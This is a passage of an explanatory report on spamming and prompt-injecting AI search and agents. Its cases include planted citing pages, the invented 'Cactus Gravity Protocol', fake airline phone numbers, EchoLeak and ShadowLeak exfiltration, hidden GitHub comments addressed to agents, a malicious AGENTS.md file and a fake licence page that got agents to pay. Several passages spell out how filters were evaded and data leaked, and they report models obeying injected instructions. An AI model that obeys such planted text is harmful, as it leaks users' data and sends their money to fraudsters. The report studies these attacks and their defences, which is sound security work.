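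Across all six methods, the success rate ranged from 0% against Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% against Gemini 3 Flash. The cheaper model in a family was usually more vulnerable. The rate was 12.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and 20.1% for DeepSeek's cheaper model compared with 9.1% for its more expensive one. Claude Sonnet often told the user that some results looked coordinated and based its answer on the others. The rate for GPT-5.4-mini was 0.8%, apparently for a different reason. It ran fewer searches than the other resistant models and seems to have relied on its training instead.

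That worked less well on subjects too new for the model to know much about. In a smaller test, Chen and colleagues asked about add-ons for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and two similar products, and planted three pages praising an add-on that doesn't exist. GPT-5.4-mini recommended it in 17 of 18 cases, the larger GPT-5.5 in 16, and Claude Sonnet in none. In the OpenClaw cases, GPT-5.4-mini also gave the command to install it, so a user who pasted the command could have run an attacker's program.

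Success rates also don't capture smaller effects. In 15% of cases where the chain of citing pages failed to win a recommendation, a judge model still rated the answer as noticeably closer to the attacker's claim. Adding a warning to check sources to the models' standing instructions cut the success rate from 31.4% to 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 17.4% to 6.1% for MiniMax M2.7.

Chen and colleagues assumed that the planted pages already ranked in the top ten, so their figures are values of $m$ with $r$ set to 1. GPT-5.4-mini drafted the planted pages and judged the answers, including its own. In a sample checked with Claude Opus 4.7, the two models' verdicts agreed.

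### A made-up concept on the live web

In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) published posts on the open web, which the simulations had avoided, and chose subjects that would do no harm. In March 2026 they put 120 questions to ten AI search products, four built mainly for the English-language web and six for the Chinese-language web, and recorded which sites the answers cited. For each product they picked the most-cited site where a new account could post, which gave nine sites, including Medium, YouTube and the Chinese portal Sohu.

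The researchers published three articles on each site. One described the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", a concept they had invented. Another argued about whether AI would replace junior programmers within five years, and the third promoted an invented keyboard. Each article contained made-up names or figures that the researchers could recognise in an answer. They then asked five questions on each topic every day for a week.

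| Topic | Products that cited a planted article within a week | Answers citing one, from the first citation on | Answers repeating a made-up detail, from the first citation on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 63% | 32% |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36% | 5% |
| Opinion on programmers' jobs | 3 of 10 | 19% | 4% |

The percentages cover only products that cited an article, starting from the day each first did so. Over the whole week and all three topics, 17.5% of the 1,004 answers cited a planted article and 7.5% repeated one of its details. Grok linked to the articles in 30 of 32 answers about the invented concept and repeated their details in 17, while Perplexity linked to them in 13 of 35 and never repeated their details.

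After the Cactus Gravity Protocol, the researchers invented ten more topics, including products, places and foods, and published one post about each on each of three sites. Nine of the ten turned up in at least one product's answers, so the first success was not just luck. The weak results were for the keyboard and the question about programmers. Plenty of people had already written about programmers' jobs, and the keyboard questions were about which one to buy, so real keyboards probably competed with the invented one. Liu and colleagues could not say which of these differences mattered, because the subject, the competition and the kind of question all changed together.

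Search Engine Journal's *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* points out that the tests can't show how easily a real seller could do the same, because none of the topics was a real brand. The tests also ended before May 2026, when Google stated that its spam policies cover attempts to manipulate AI answers.

Sellers can buy planted recommendations as a ready-made service. Liu and colleagues paid a Chinese GEO provider $14 to promote an invented imaging technique. Within 28 minutes, the provider had published 13 posts on five sites. An hour later, ByteDance's assistant Doubao cited one of them and repeated its made-up details. The provider used accounts that had previously posted for unrelated businesses. This history makes the accounts look more established than new ones, but platforms can also look for it.

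One purchase that reached one assistant is weak evidence of how often such services succeed. But at the commission of about $50 a sale that spam pharmacies paid in 2008, a single extra sale would more than cover the $14 price. At a price this low, rivals can easily copy each other and end up in the sellers' dilemma seen in the experiments on Bing.

### False customer-service numbers

Fraudsters also plant text for AI assistants to repeat. In September 2026, three Israeli security researchers, Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz, reported a campaign to plant false customer-service numbers for 374 well-known brands. According to Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability*, the brands include Delta, Lufthansa, Airbnb and Chase. The fraudsters publish thousands of posts a day on social media and on government and university websites. They write the numbers with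 emojis and unusual characters so that the numbers get past filters but AI systems can still read them. Someone who asks an assistant how to change a flight may receive the number of a call centre that sounds professional and charges far more than the airline would.

Kurir's *Pitate ChatGPT za pomoć, a on vas može poslati prevarantima* adds that the researchers found tens of thousands of such pages and called some of the numbers. The people who answered offered help with a booking or a bank account, and could then turn the conversation to card details. Nobody knows how many people have lost money. The Japanese business magazine Toyo Keizai reports that Aurascape, an American security company, had already analysed the method in December 2025 and named it "LLM phone number poisoning".

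Google told the three researchers that misleading AI-generated information was "out of scope" for its programme that rewards people for reporting security flaws. OpenAI closed their report as "not reproducible", because a model's answers vary from one query to the next. Several of the impersonated companies said that nobody had broken into their systems, so the problem was not theirs to solve.

OpenAI's reason would make sense for an ordinary software bug, which engineers need to reproduce before they can fix it, but a false number is still worth planting for a fraudster if it appears in one answer out of twenty, because many people ask. To judge a report like this one, a company would have to ask the same question many times and measure how often the false number came up.

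In October, The Points Guy's *Travel scammers are tricking Google's AI bots with fake search results* (2026) described how some of the fake phone numbers get onto respectable sites. Fraudsters break into the websites of universities, charities and government bodies and leave PDF files that the administrators don't notice. One traveller, Marcia Hannon, needed to change flights with Swiss International Air Lines for a group in their 70s and 80s. The number on their tickets didn't work, and after an hour nobody had answered her in the online chat. She called a number that Google displayed and signed a form with the airline's logo, and an unrelated merchant charged her card $4,500. American Express flagged the charge as suspicious.

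Travel Noire's *Scammers Are Manipulating Google's AI Search Results To Target Travelers* (2026) reports that Google's AI Mode recommended a "Primary US escalation line" for the airline Swiss and cited a fertility clinic's hacked website. Rutgers University found and removed fraudulent files after the reporter alerted it. Google said it was still strengthening its systems against spam.

Fraudsters also get fake shops into AI answers. ChatGPT recommended copies of Russell & Bromley's website, and the scam-checking service Ask Silver also found a copy of the furnishings retailer Dunelm's site. In TechSpot's *PSA*, an Ask Silver employee suggests that someone may have "poisoned" the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI said it had removed the sites from its search index, which suggests that ChatGPT found them by searching.

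### When planting works

Planting works best in a data void, a topic on which little else has been written. Germain published his hot-dog ranking in a single blog post, and leading AI systems cited it within 24 hours, according to The News International's *You can easily trick AI into spreading lies, experts warn*. In 2024 a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström published fake papers about an invented disease, "bixonimania". Dagens' *Scientists invented fake disease* reports that the papers thanked people at Starfleet Academy and included a statement that the papers were made up. Within weeks, Microsoft's Copilot was calling the disease "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Chatbots did not always repeat the false claim, and the same chatbot could call the disease real or fake depending on how the question was worded.

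Data voids produce false answers even without an attacker. In 2025 Perplexity gave the SEO consultant Lily Ray an answer about a Google ranking update that never happened. As she recounts in Search Engine Journal's *The AI Slop Loop* (2026), both of its sources were machine-written posts on SEO agency blogs, and other sites had copied the story from each other. So a false answer in a data void is weak evidence that anyone planted it.

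Data voids also exist around famous companies. Millions of pages mention Delta or Lufthansa, but when a person with a disrupted flight asks for a special number to reach a human quickly, hardly any reliable page gives one, because many companies have no such number. Russell & Bromley was also well known, but after it stopped trading independently, it no longer had its own website for a search engine to prefer.

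Attackers also need a site that assistants already read. Liu and colleagues found that 20 sites supplied from 21% of citations (for DeepSeek) to 71% (for Baidu's assistant Wenxin). Six to ten of each product's ten most-cited sites let ordinary users publish. The researchers opened accounts on 22 platforms and rated 15 easy or moderate both to join and to post on. Reddit was among the harder ones, because it requires new users to earn a reputation and deletes a lot of content. The Reddit comments simulated in the Cornell Tech study would therefore take more work to place than the simulation assumed.

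To measure how much the choice of site matters, Liu and colleagues wrote pairs of matching articles about five little-known places. They put one of each pair on a site that AI products cited often and the other on a site that they cited rarely or never. The article on the often-cited site showed up first every time. Among the other sites, the best result came only after 20 posts, and 40 posts on a blog the researchers hosted themselves produced nothing within a week. More posts on an often-cited site brought more citations, but less than proportionally. Products cited a topic with one post on Sohu 24 times and a topic with 20 posts 128 times, though the topics were different, so other factors may have contributed.

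Removing the posts did not immediately undo their effect. Liu and colleagues deleted the articles used in their main experiment after eleven days, and Doubao was still citing some of them four days later. Globes reports that AI systems keep drawing on archived copies of pages with false phone numbers after a site has taken down the original.

Small and new brands probably gain the most from planting, because an unknown name has no reputation to contradict the planted text. The evidence is indirect, since researchers used invented brands to avoid misleading anyone. Kriplani and Wang (2026), in *Characterizing Adversarial GEO via Implicit Brand Injection*, showed how little text planting can take. They had language models rewrite one sentence in each of 1,000 informational articles to mention an invented brand once, without praising it, recommending it or claiming it was better than others.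 A test system then answered each question using the ten passages that best matched it.

For questions closely tied to the article, the passage with the brand was among the ten passages in 76% to 82% of cases. For broader questions on the same subject, it was there in 45% to 48%. GPT-5-mini named the brand in about a third of its answers to the broader questions. In 18% to 25%, it presented the brand as something the user could choose, although the articles had only mentioned it. In a small test, eight readers judged the altered paragraphs promotional 31% of the time.

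These rates are high partly because Kriplani and Wang left product round-ups and articles with many brand names out of the collection, so the invented brand had few rivals. The system also used no signals of a site's reputation. On the open web, an article about running would compete with thousands that name real shoes.

Kriplani and Wang suggest that a system should require several independent sources before it names an unfamiliar company. That would stop a single planted sentence from working. But Chen and colleagues found that models are most easily persuaded by several planted pages that only seem independent, so the system would also have to find out who wrote them. The rule would also hurt honest new companies, which few independent sources cover yet. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had resisted every attack, showed this problem with OpenClaw, a real product. When the researchers asked it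 about OpenClaw add-ons with no planted pages in the results, it denied in eight of ten cases that OpenClaw or its add-ons were genuine.

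## Attacks on agents that act, 2025 to 2026

A planted recommendation earns its author nothing until a person acts on it. Marcia Hannon, for example, lost money to a fake airline phone number only after she called it. An agent that can send mail, run commands or make payments can act on planted content itself, often when nobody has read the message that contained it.

This changes the arithmetic of spam. In the formula for AI search, $p = r \times m \times b$, the last factor is the user's decision to buy. If an agent can act without asking, that factor drops out, and the attacker only needs the agent to read the text and act on it:

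$$p = r \times m$$

Storm's pharmacy spam produced about 0.08 sales per million messages, or less than a thousandth of a sale per 10,000. If 10,000 assistants read an email with a hidden instruction and one in a thousand followed it, the attacker would get into ten mailboxes. The contents of a company mailbox may also be worth far more than a $50 commission on pills.

### From an incoming email to leaked data

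Microsoft 365 Copilot is an office assistant that answers questions from an employee's mail, files and chats. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security, which sells protection for AI systems, told Microsoft that a single email from a stranger could make Copilot leak what it had read, a flaw they called EchoLeak. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives the discoverers' account.

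The attack began with an ordinary-looking email. Microsoft screened incoming text for injected instructions, but the researchers worded theirs as requests to the human recipient and never mentioned AI, so the filter missed them. The email then stayed in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot a question that caused Copilot to retrieve it. To make this more likely, the researchers covered many office subjects in one long email. Retrieval systems usually split long texts into passages, so each passage was another chance to match a question.

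Copilot now had the stranger's instructions and the company's documents in the same input. It followed the instructions, picked out the most sensitive information and put it into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's browser automatically tried to load the image, and that request carried the information to the attacker. Microsoft had tried to prevent this by removing outside links from answers and allowing images only from approved sites. The researchers found a form of link that the filter missed and an approved Microsoft service that would pass the request on.

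People call such an attack "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to open the email or follow a link. But the victim still has to ask Copilot a question that brings up the email.

Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025 and disclosed it on June 11. It rated the severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's vulnerability database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, call it the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. Thousands of companies did use the product, but the only known attackers were the researchers.

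Willison (2025), who had named prompt injection three years earlier, wrote that he had seen similar attacks on a dozen products. He blames a combination he calls the "lethal trifecta", in which a system can read private data, take in text from strangers and send data out. Copilot could not send email, but it met the last condition because loading an image was enough to send data out.

ChatGPT's Deep Research met all three when users connected it to Gmail. In an attack called ShadowLeak, researchers sent an email with hidden instructions telling the agent to find sensitive messages and visit a web address containing them. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's employer might have seen no trace of it on its own network. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, again with no known victims. In 2026, according to TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*,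 researchers at Salt Labs got Manus, a general-purpose agent, to run code they had put in an email. The company behind Manus has since fixed the flaw.

### Hidden text on GitHub

Strangers can also reach agents through GitHub. Anyone with an account can file an issue (a bug report or request) on most public projects, and some projects use AI agents to sort new issues or review proposed changes. These agents often have access tokens that let them alter the project. GitHub doesn't display HTML comments, so the people running a project may see a normal bug report while their agent also receives the hidden text.

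In November 2026, Nakibly and Babo (2026), of the security company Radware, published *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, which reported how often people do this. They examined 142.7 million issues, proposed changes and comments from August 2025 to September 2026, though they had only a small sample of the comments.

The researchers first searched for typical injection phrases, as Khodayari and colleagues had done on the web. In one month of GitHub text they found 123 candidates, but 116 were false alarms, mostly ordinary English and people discussing security. They then looked for any text that GitHub hides, whatever its wording, and found it in 4.9 million items. Two language models narrowed these to 13,141, of which 60% contained only text that GitHub had copied from a project's own templates. The researchers had to check the rest by hand because only 32 of the 1,019 items that the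 second model had labelled as attacks were attacks.

That left 2,281 items with hidden text addressed to AI, or about one in 63,000.

| Purpose | Items | Who mostly wrote it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directing a project's own agents | 1,519 | The project's owners, members and leads (94%) | An agent claims a task so that others skip it |
| Steering what an AI writes | 374 | Project members and contributors (84%) | A request for code reviews in Japanese |
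| Restricting or exposing agents | 345 | Project members and contributors (86%) | A rule that agents must not fill in the part meant for people |
| Attacking someone else's agent | 43 | Outsiders (at least 29) and one account's bait (11) | A false notice that someone has already approved the issue |

Two thirds of the hidden text came from projects directing their own agents. Such messages grew from 1.9 to 10.1 per million new issues and proposed changes between June and September 2026, while attacks showed no clear trend. These messages also create a risk, because anyone who can comment can type the same text. Forty-seven of the messages, across ten projects, recorded an approval or a skipped check. Nakibly and Babo found no attack that copied a project's real messages, and they did not test whether the projects' agents check who wrote a message.

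Attacks were rare, at about one in 3.3 million items, but many of the attackers had prepared. In 24 of the 43 cases they addressed a particular agent that the project ran, and in nine they named its tools or output settings, which they could have learned only by reading the project's files. In 19 cases they tried to steal secrets such as access tokens, and in eight they tried to change an agent's verdict. Some of the attackers were probably security researchers, since six attacks sent data to services that researchers use to prove that an attack worked.

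The other 16 tried to make the agent work for the attacker, and these came closest to ordinary spam. One account filed the same issue in eleven of its own projects, requiring any agent that took on the task to follow the account and star all its projects. Stars are GitHub's measure of popularity, so this resembles a link farm in which other people's agents supply the links. In another case, a player of a small Discord game asked the game's coding agent for a new command, with a hidden request to award him a million points whenever anyone used the command.

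Some legitimate projects also used hidden text for advertising. One asked every agent to put its promotional header on new files "even outside" the project, which would spread the advertisement into other people's work. Nakibly and Babo classed this as steering, not an attack, though it fits the definition of spam. They also searched the introductory pages of the two million most popular projects and found hidden text for AI in 107. One page had a coded instruction to buy the project's own cryptocurrency tokens.

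The researchers tested each of the 43 attacks on five models, which acted as the targeted agent with simulated tools. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small, fast model, obeyed eight of them (19%), one only partly. Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra obeyed none. When the researchers removed the HTML comments first, no model carried out an attack.

Each model was tested on each attack only once. A model that followed the attacker's instructions one time in twenty would still have about an 11% chance of resisting all 43 attacks, so a score of zero does not mean a model is immune. Luna's weak result matters more than the average, because projects have a reason to use a cheap model for an agent that reads every new issue. Seven of Luna's eight failures occurred when it was sorting issues. Opus avoided the attacks partly by returning no answer in 22 cases, which also left the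 real work undone.

Attackers have plenty of time to find a weak model. On November 10, 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online, some in issues that the projects had closed months earlier.

### An instruction file in the Downloads folder

Developers often leave standing instructions for coding agents in a file called AGENTS.md, which an agent reads when it starts work in the folder containing the file. Anyone who can place such a file there can instruct the agent. Nakibly and Babo cite laboratory research in which poisoned instruction files, templates and outside tools hijacked AI coding editors in up to 84% of cases.

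In October 2026 the security company Forever Security reported finding such a file on a customer's computer. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* says the file looked like ordinary engineering notes but ordered the agent to install a malicious program and hand over the tokens that keep a user logged in. The company said it stopped the attack before it did meaningful damage. It could not establish how the file arrived but assumed that a hacked website had made the browser download it.

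The researchers reproduced the attack on OpenAI's Codex and on Claude Code. They say the companies have nothing to patch, because agents read these files by design. The attack works only if a user starts an agent in the Downloads folder, which probably limits it, but people do ask agents to tidy or open downloaded files. The evidence is one case described by a company that sells security services, so it doesn't show how common such files are.

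### A three-dollar licence

In July 2026 the security company Zscaler described websites that tried to make agents pay. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* begins with a site that posed as the documentation for a Python library. Its operators filled the page with keywords so that it would rank in searches for the library. They presented a $3 licence as the solution to an error, both in hidden text and in structured data. An agent could pay by card or send about the same amount in cryptocurrency, and would receive a fake key. The page also showed the offer openly, to catch human developers.

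Zscaler tested the page on an agent with a simulated payment tool, running the agent on 26 different models. It made the payment when running on four of them: two versions of Meta's Llama 3, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zscaler calls this "measurable real-world impact", but no real money moved, and the company had deliberately given the agent no spending limit.

The result still suggests why a fraudster might bother. If every model sent the same number of agents to the page, four payments in 26 visits would earn

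$$\tfrac{4}{26} \times \$3 \approx \$0.46$$

per visit. In the Storm experiment, 28 of 10,522 visitors to the pharmacy tried to buy, and at a commission of $50 each visit was worth about $0.13. The comparison flatters the fake licence, since real agents may have spending limits or ask the user first, and many run on models that did not pay. But an attacker who asks for only $3 can apparently do as well per visitor as a pharmacy whose orders averaged $100.

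The second site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained hidden instructions to rank it first among sources on DeBank. GPT-5.4 accepted the copy as genuine when given the page alongside other sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so when given only that page. No model made this mistake when Zscaler also supplied the real site.

It isn't clear whether any agent outside Zscaler's tests has paid. The cryptocurrency account on the fake documentation page had received money, but in larger amounts than the page asked for, so Zscaler thinks the operator may have used it in earlier attacks. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in its database of AI incidents, says the campaigns caused financial losses, but an AI system wrote that summary, and Zscaler's report does not support the claim.

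### Publishing add-ons for agents

An add-on lets an agent do something new, such as book a table or search a database. The developer writes the name and description that an agent or its user reads when choosing an add-on, so a listing can serve as an advertisement. Nestaas and colleagues had already shown how much a plugin's description can matter.

The operator of the fake documentation site also published ten projects on GitHub under the name Open-Agent-Utilities. Judging by their names, they offered tools for tasks such as getting restaurant reservations, automating visa applications and collecting free images. Zscaler found that each one led to a website with hidden instructions for agents. The projects work much as doorway pages did in web search.

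A harmless-looking browser extension can exploit the access of a more trusted one. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, describes research by Manifold Security on Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's assistant for the Chrome browser. Any other extension in the same browser could imitate a user's click and make Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. Manifold considered the flaw more serious for people who had switched on a mode called "Act without asking". An attacker would first have to persuade someone to install an extension, which is harder than sending an email, but extensions can reach many users through a store that people trust.

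Nakibly and Babo did not search add-on directories or agents' instruction files, so the low attack rate they found is not evidence of how much spam those places contain.

### What shopping agents buy

When an agent chooses and pays for a product, a seller can profit without stealing anything. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) used a mock online shop to measure what affects the choice. Each page showed eight products from one category in two rows of four, copied from real Amazon listings, and an agent picked one to buy for a typical person. The researchers made 500 versions of the page for each of eight categories, randomly changing the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and labels, so a label could not reflect real quality.

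They then estimated an effect $\beta$ for each change. If the agent would otherwise pick a product with probability $p$, the change gives a new probability $p'$ that satisfies

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{\beta} \times \frac{p}{1-p}$$

For Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" badge had an estimated effect of 1.06 on the log-odds of a product being chosen, which multiplies the odds by 2.89. The badge would therefore raise a 10% chance to 24.3% (odds of 0.111 become 0.321, and 0.321 / 1.321 = 0.243). The table starts from the same 10% for all three models. The row for reviews is calculated from the researchers' estimates.

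| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Average rating 0.1 points higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Twice as many reviews | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

A shop awards its own badges, so an outside seller can't easily fake one. Ratings and reviews are easier to fake, and people have been selling fake ones for two decades. With GPT-4.1 as the shopping agent, a seller who doubled the number of reviews could charge 37% more without losing sales. The figure was 19% for Claude and 17% for Gemini.

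The penalty for the "Sponsored" label also favours spammers. Honest advertisers lose some of the benefit of the better position they pay for because the shop labels them, while someone who plants praise in a forum gets no label. Claude picked a product about five times as often when it appeared in the best places in the top row as when it appeared in the bottom right corner, and an instruction to ignore position did little to change such preferences.

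Allouah and colleagues also had a language model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the buying agent, without inventing features. They ran 200 trials before the change and 200 after. The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini. Three quarters of the cases showed no significant change, but one phone cover's share rose by 23.6 points.

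Sellers can't count on such gains lasting. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official version, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top one. The agents also had only a vague request and eight short listings, so the effects might be weaker for a user with firm requirements. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may choose differently.

In Allouah's shop the products could not answer back. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, a project by Microsoft with a researcher from Arizona State University, simulated a market where businesses had agents too. In the larger version, 100 customers' agents searched for restaurants or contractors among 300 businesses, asked about prices and services, received offers and paid. The researchers measured each customer's gain as

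$$U = V \times F - P$$

where $V$ is what the order is worth to the customer, $F$ is 1 if it meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, and $P$ is the price. They set $V$ at twice the average price. If a meal costs $10 on average, a suitable one for $9 leaves the customer $11 better off, and an unsuitable one for $9 leaves them $9 worse off.

All the models tended to accept the first offer they received. Replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage that offering better quality did. A program can reply instantly at almost no cost, so spammers could gain this advantage more cheaply than they could fake a link or a review.

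When the researchers increased the number of search results in the restaurant market from three to 100, the customers' total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. (They ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, which may have hurt it.) Most models contacted only a few of the businesses on a longer list. The researchers suspect that longer lists led the agents to talk to more unsuitable businesses and then accept one of their early offers. Someone who filled a market with fake sellers would also lengthen the lists.

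Bansal and colleagues also tested dishonest descriptions. Some restaurants falsely claimed a Michelin guide listing or a James Beard award nomination. Others invented satisfied customers, warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants or included instructions to the customer's agent. The researchers report weaknesses across the models they tested. As with the false refund offer on an airline ticket, the agent can't tell from the description that an award is false, so it has to check with whoever gives the award.

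### Access and recorded losses

These attacks threaten only people who have given an agent access to something of value. The best available figures come from Menlo Ventures, an investment firm with an interest in the industry's growth. According to its 2026 report, as quoted in TechRadar's article on Manus, consumers have given agents access to email (36%), web browsers (33%), messaging apps (31%), cloud storage (29%), calendars (27%), health apps (23%) and financial accounts (20%). TechRadar doesn't say whether these are shares of all consumers or only of those who use agents. If they cover only agent users, far fewer people are exposed. The figures also don't show how many agents can act without asking permission.

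| Case | What researchers showed | What attackers tried | Recorded loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak and ShadowLeak | One email could extract private data | No known attempts | None |
| Hidden text on GitHub | One of five models obeyed 8 of 43 attacks | 43 attacks in about a year | Not investigated |
| File in the Downloads folder | Codex and Claude Code followed it | One customer's computer | No meaningful damage, according to Forever Security |
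| Fake software licence | 4 of 26 models paid in a simulation | A live site, with related sites | None confirmed |
| Shopping agents | Labels, position and speed changed what agents bought | Not studied | Not studied |

The lack of recorded losses is only weak evidence that agents are safe. The EchoLeak email included an instruction not to mention the email, and a successful leak would have looked to the employee like a broken image. A company might not notice a $3 software licence either. The people who did report losses, such as the developer who ran ChatGPT's code and the traveller who called the false number, had taken the last step themselves and could work out afterwards what had gone wrong.

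## Technical defences for assistants

For an assistant to repeat a stranger's text, a search engine has to find the text and the model has to accept it. For an agent to act on the text, a tool also has to carry out the action. Developers can put a defence at each of these stages.

### What search already filters out

*Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) measured how much traditional web spam reaches AI answers. The researchers ran 11,800 search terms on Google, saved the top 50 results for each and used classifiers to identify spam. They then built 1,000 pairs, each matching a query with a spam page that had ranked for it. The pages used five techniques: keyword stuffing, link farms, cloaking, redirects planted on trusted sites, and illicit advertisements mixed into copied news or other legitimate text.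 The researchers ran each query three times on nine AI search systems, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity.

The table follows 10,000 attempts through the three stages, using the average rates.

| Stage | How a spam page fails there | Share stopped at this stage | Attempts left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreting the question | The system decides not to search | 15.7% | 8,430 |
| Search | The page is not among the results | 98.2% | 152 |
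| Writing the answer | The model does not cite the page | 85.2% | 22 |

Together the stages stopped 99.78% of the attempts, but spam detection was only partly responsible. ChatGPT did not search for 75.8% of the queries, mostly because it treated them as statements. Most systems also rewrite the user's query before searching. When the researchers ran the rewritten queries on Google, 98% no longer brought up the spam page, which the spammer had tuned to one exact wording. The sample also favours the AI systems, since any system that reads only a few results would miss a page that ranked fortieth on Google. The models date from 2024 and early 2025.

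ChatGPT also drew more of its links from high-ranking domains than Google did. That keeps out disposable spam sites, but it helps anyone who gets text onto a trusted site, such as the fraudsters who left false airline phone numbers on university servers.

Chen and colleagues then tested text written for the model on 450 blog sites, which they set up in nine groups of 50. One group was plain, one used an old spam technique, and seven used changes such as shorter paragraphs. The researchers asked the systems for product recommendations from these sites only. If the changes made no difference, each group would supply about 11% of the sites that reached the answer. On Perplexity, sites with paragraphs cut to half their length supplied 37.5%, sites stuffed with guesses at how the system would rewrite the user's query supplied 25%, and plain sites supplied none.

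This study is the basis for Li and colleagues' claim that manipulation aimed at the model still works, but its two experiments are not equivalent, because the old spam had to compete with the whole web while the tailored pages competed only with each other. The posts about the Cactus Gravity Protocol are better evidence that tailored text can get through a real search, at least when nobody else has written about the subject.

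### Filters for garbled or harmful text

Once a page is in the results, a filter can examine its wording and, for example, remove text with high perplexity. *GEO-BENCH* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 ways of promoting an item in a list ranked by a model, using 729 items. Strings optimised with the model's weights raised a description's perplexity to between 1.6 and 9 times that of the original. Every fluent method in the main comparison lowered it, as the Cornell Tech team had found with planted forum comments.

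The garbled strings that a perplexity filter removes were also the weakest attacks. They moved at most 10% of items to first place when the attacker did not know the ranking system's instructions. An attacker who repeatedly tested fluent wordings on the system and improved the best ones moved 24%.

General safety filters do little better, because a false product claim contains nothing toxic or illegal. In *Counter-GEO-Bench*, Zheng, Zhao and Yang (2026) paired each of 247 questions with five web pages. For each question, a language model rewrote one page to include a false claim, backed by made-up experts, studies or reviews. Three open-weight models then answered from the five pages. An answer scored 1 if it asserted the claim and 0.5 if it hedged.

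| Defence | What it checks | Average attack score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 55.7% |
| Granite Guardian (IBM) | Whether a passage is harmful | 54.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | Whether a passage breaks a safety policy | 52.5% |
| NeMo Self-Check (Nvidia) | Whether the retrieved passages support the answer | 51.1% (two models) |
| C-GEO Guard (the researchers' own) | Whether a passage resembles known false rewrites | 29.2% |

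The Nvidia check compares the answer with the same passages the model has read, so an answer that repeats a lie from one of them counts as well supported. With the model Qwen, the check blocked 12 answers based on untouched pages and eight based on manipulated ones. With Llama 4, the attack score fell to 0.4%, but the check also blocked 98.4% of the answers based on untouched pages. The average in the table excludes Llama 4.

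A filter can also make answers worse. With Granite Guardian as the filter, Llama 4's answers got worse on 74 questions and better on 57. Zheng and colleagues explain that a filter sometimes removes an honest passage that contradicts the false claim, which leaves the model with no evidence of disagreement.

Their own detector learned from pairs of rewrites of the same page, one accurate and one false. It cut the attack score by almost half and flagged 2.3% of passages from untouched pages. Against false rewrites produced from independently written instructions, the score fell less, from 50.6% to 34.4%. The detector cannot look anything up, so it must be recognising how the false versions are written. The researchers did not test an attacker who knew about the detector and changed the style.

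### Detecting persuasion

Some promotional text gives itself away by arguing too hard. In Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *SCI-Defense*, one seller's listing for an engine hose tells a story of trying several brands, runs down named rivals and ends with a verdict. The story moved the hose from tenth place to first in a model's ranking. Yu's team had a language model score every listing from 0 to 1 on five devices: appeals to authority, claims of popularity, urgency, comparison with rivals, and a narrative that leads the reader to a choice. The scores combine as

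$$S = \max\left(\sum_{j=1}^{5} w_j s_j,\; 0.5 + 0.6\,(m - 0.65)\right)$$

where $s_j$ is the score for each device, the weights $w_j$ add up to 1, and $m$ is the highest of the five scores. The second term applies only when $m$ is at least 0.65. The system demotes any listing for which $S$ reaches 0.55. A single device at 0.8 gives 0.59, which is enough. A listing that scores 0.7 on three devices and nothing on the others gets 0.53 and passes.

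On 1,152 attacks, the judge caught 89.6% of those written as step-by-step reasoning and 96.2% of those written as reviews, and it flagged 1.2% of honest texts. A perplexity filter caught 3% and 5% of the attacks, respectively. A simple rule against long listings did almost as well as the judge, because the attacks were typically more than three times as long as honest descriptions. When the researchers cut the attacks to the length of honest descriptions, the length rule failed completely, but the judge could still distinguish many of them from honest ones. The shortened attacks also lost most of their effect, with about 18% reaching the top three instead of 51%. The judge missed most of those that succeeded.

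The system did much worse on text that does not argue.

| What the seller adds | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Endorsements by authorities, or fake popularity | 100% |
| Invented quotations from experts | 69.8% |
| Invented references | 12.7% |
| Made-up statistics | 2.7% |
| A more confident tone | 2.1% |
| A list of every conceivable use | 0.8% |

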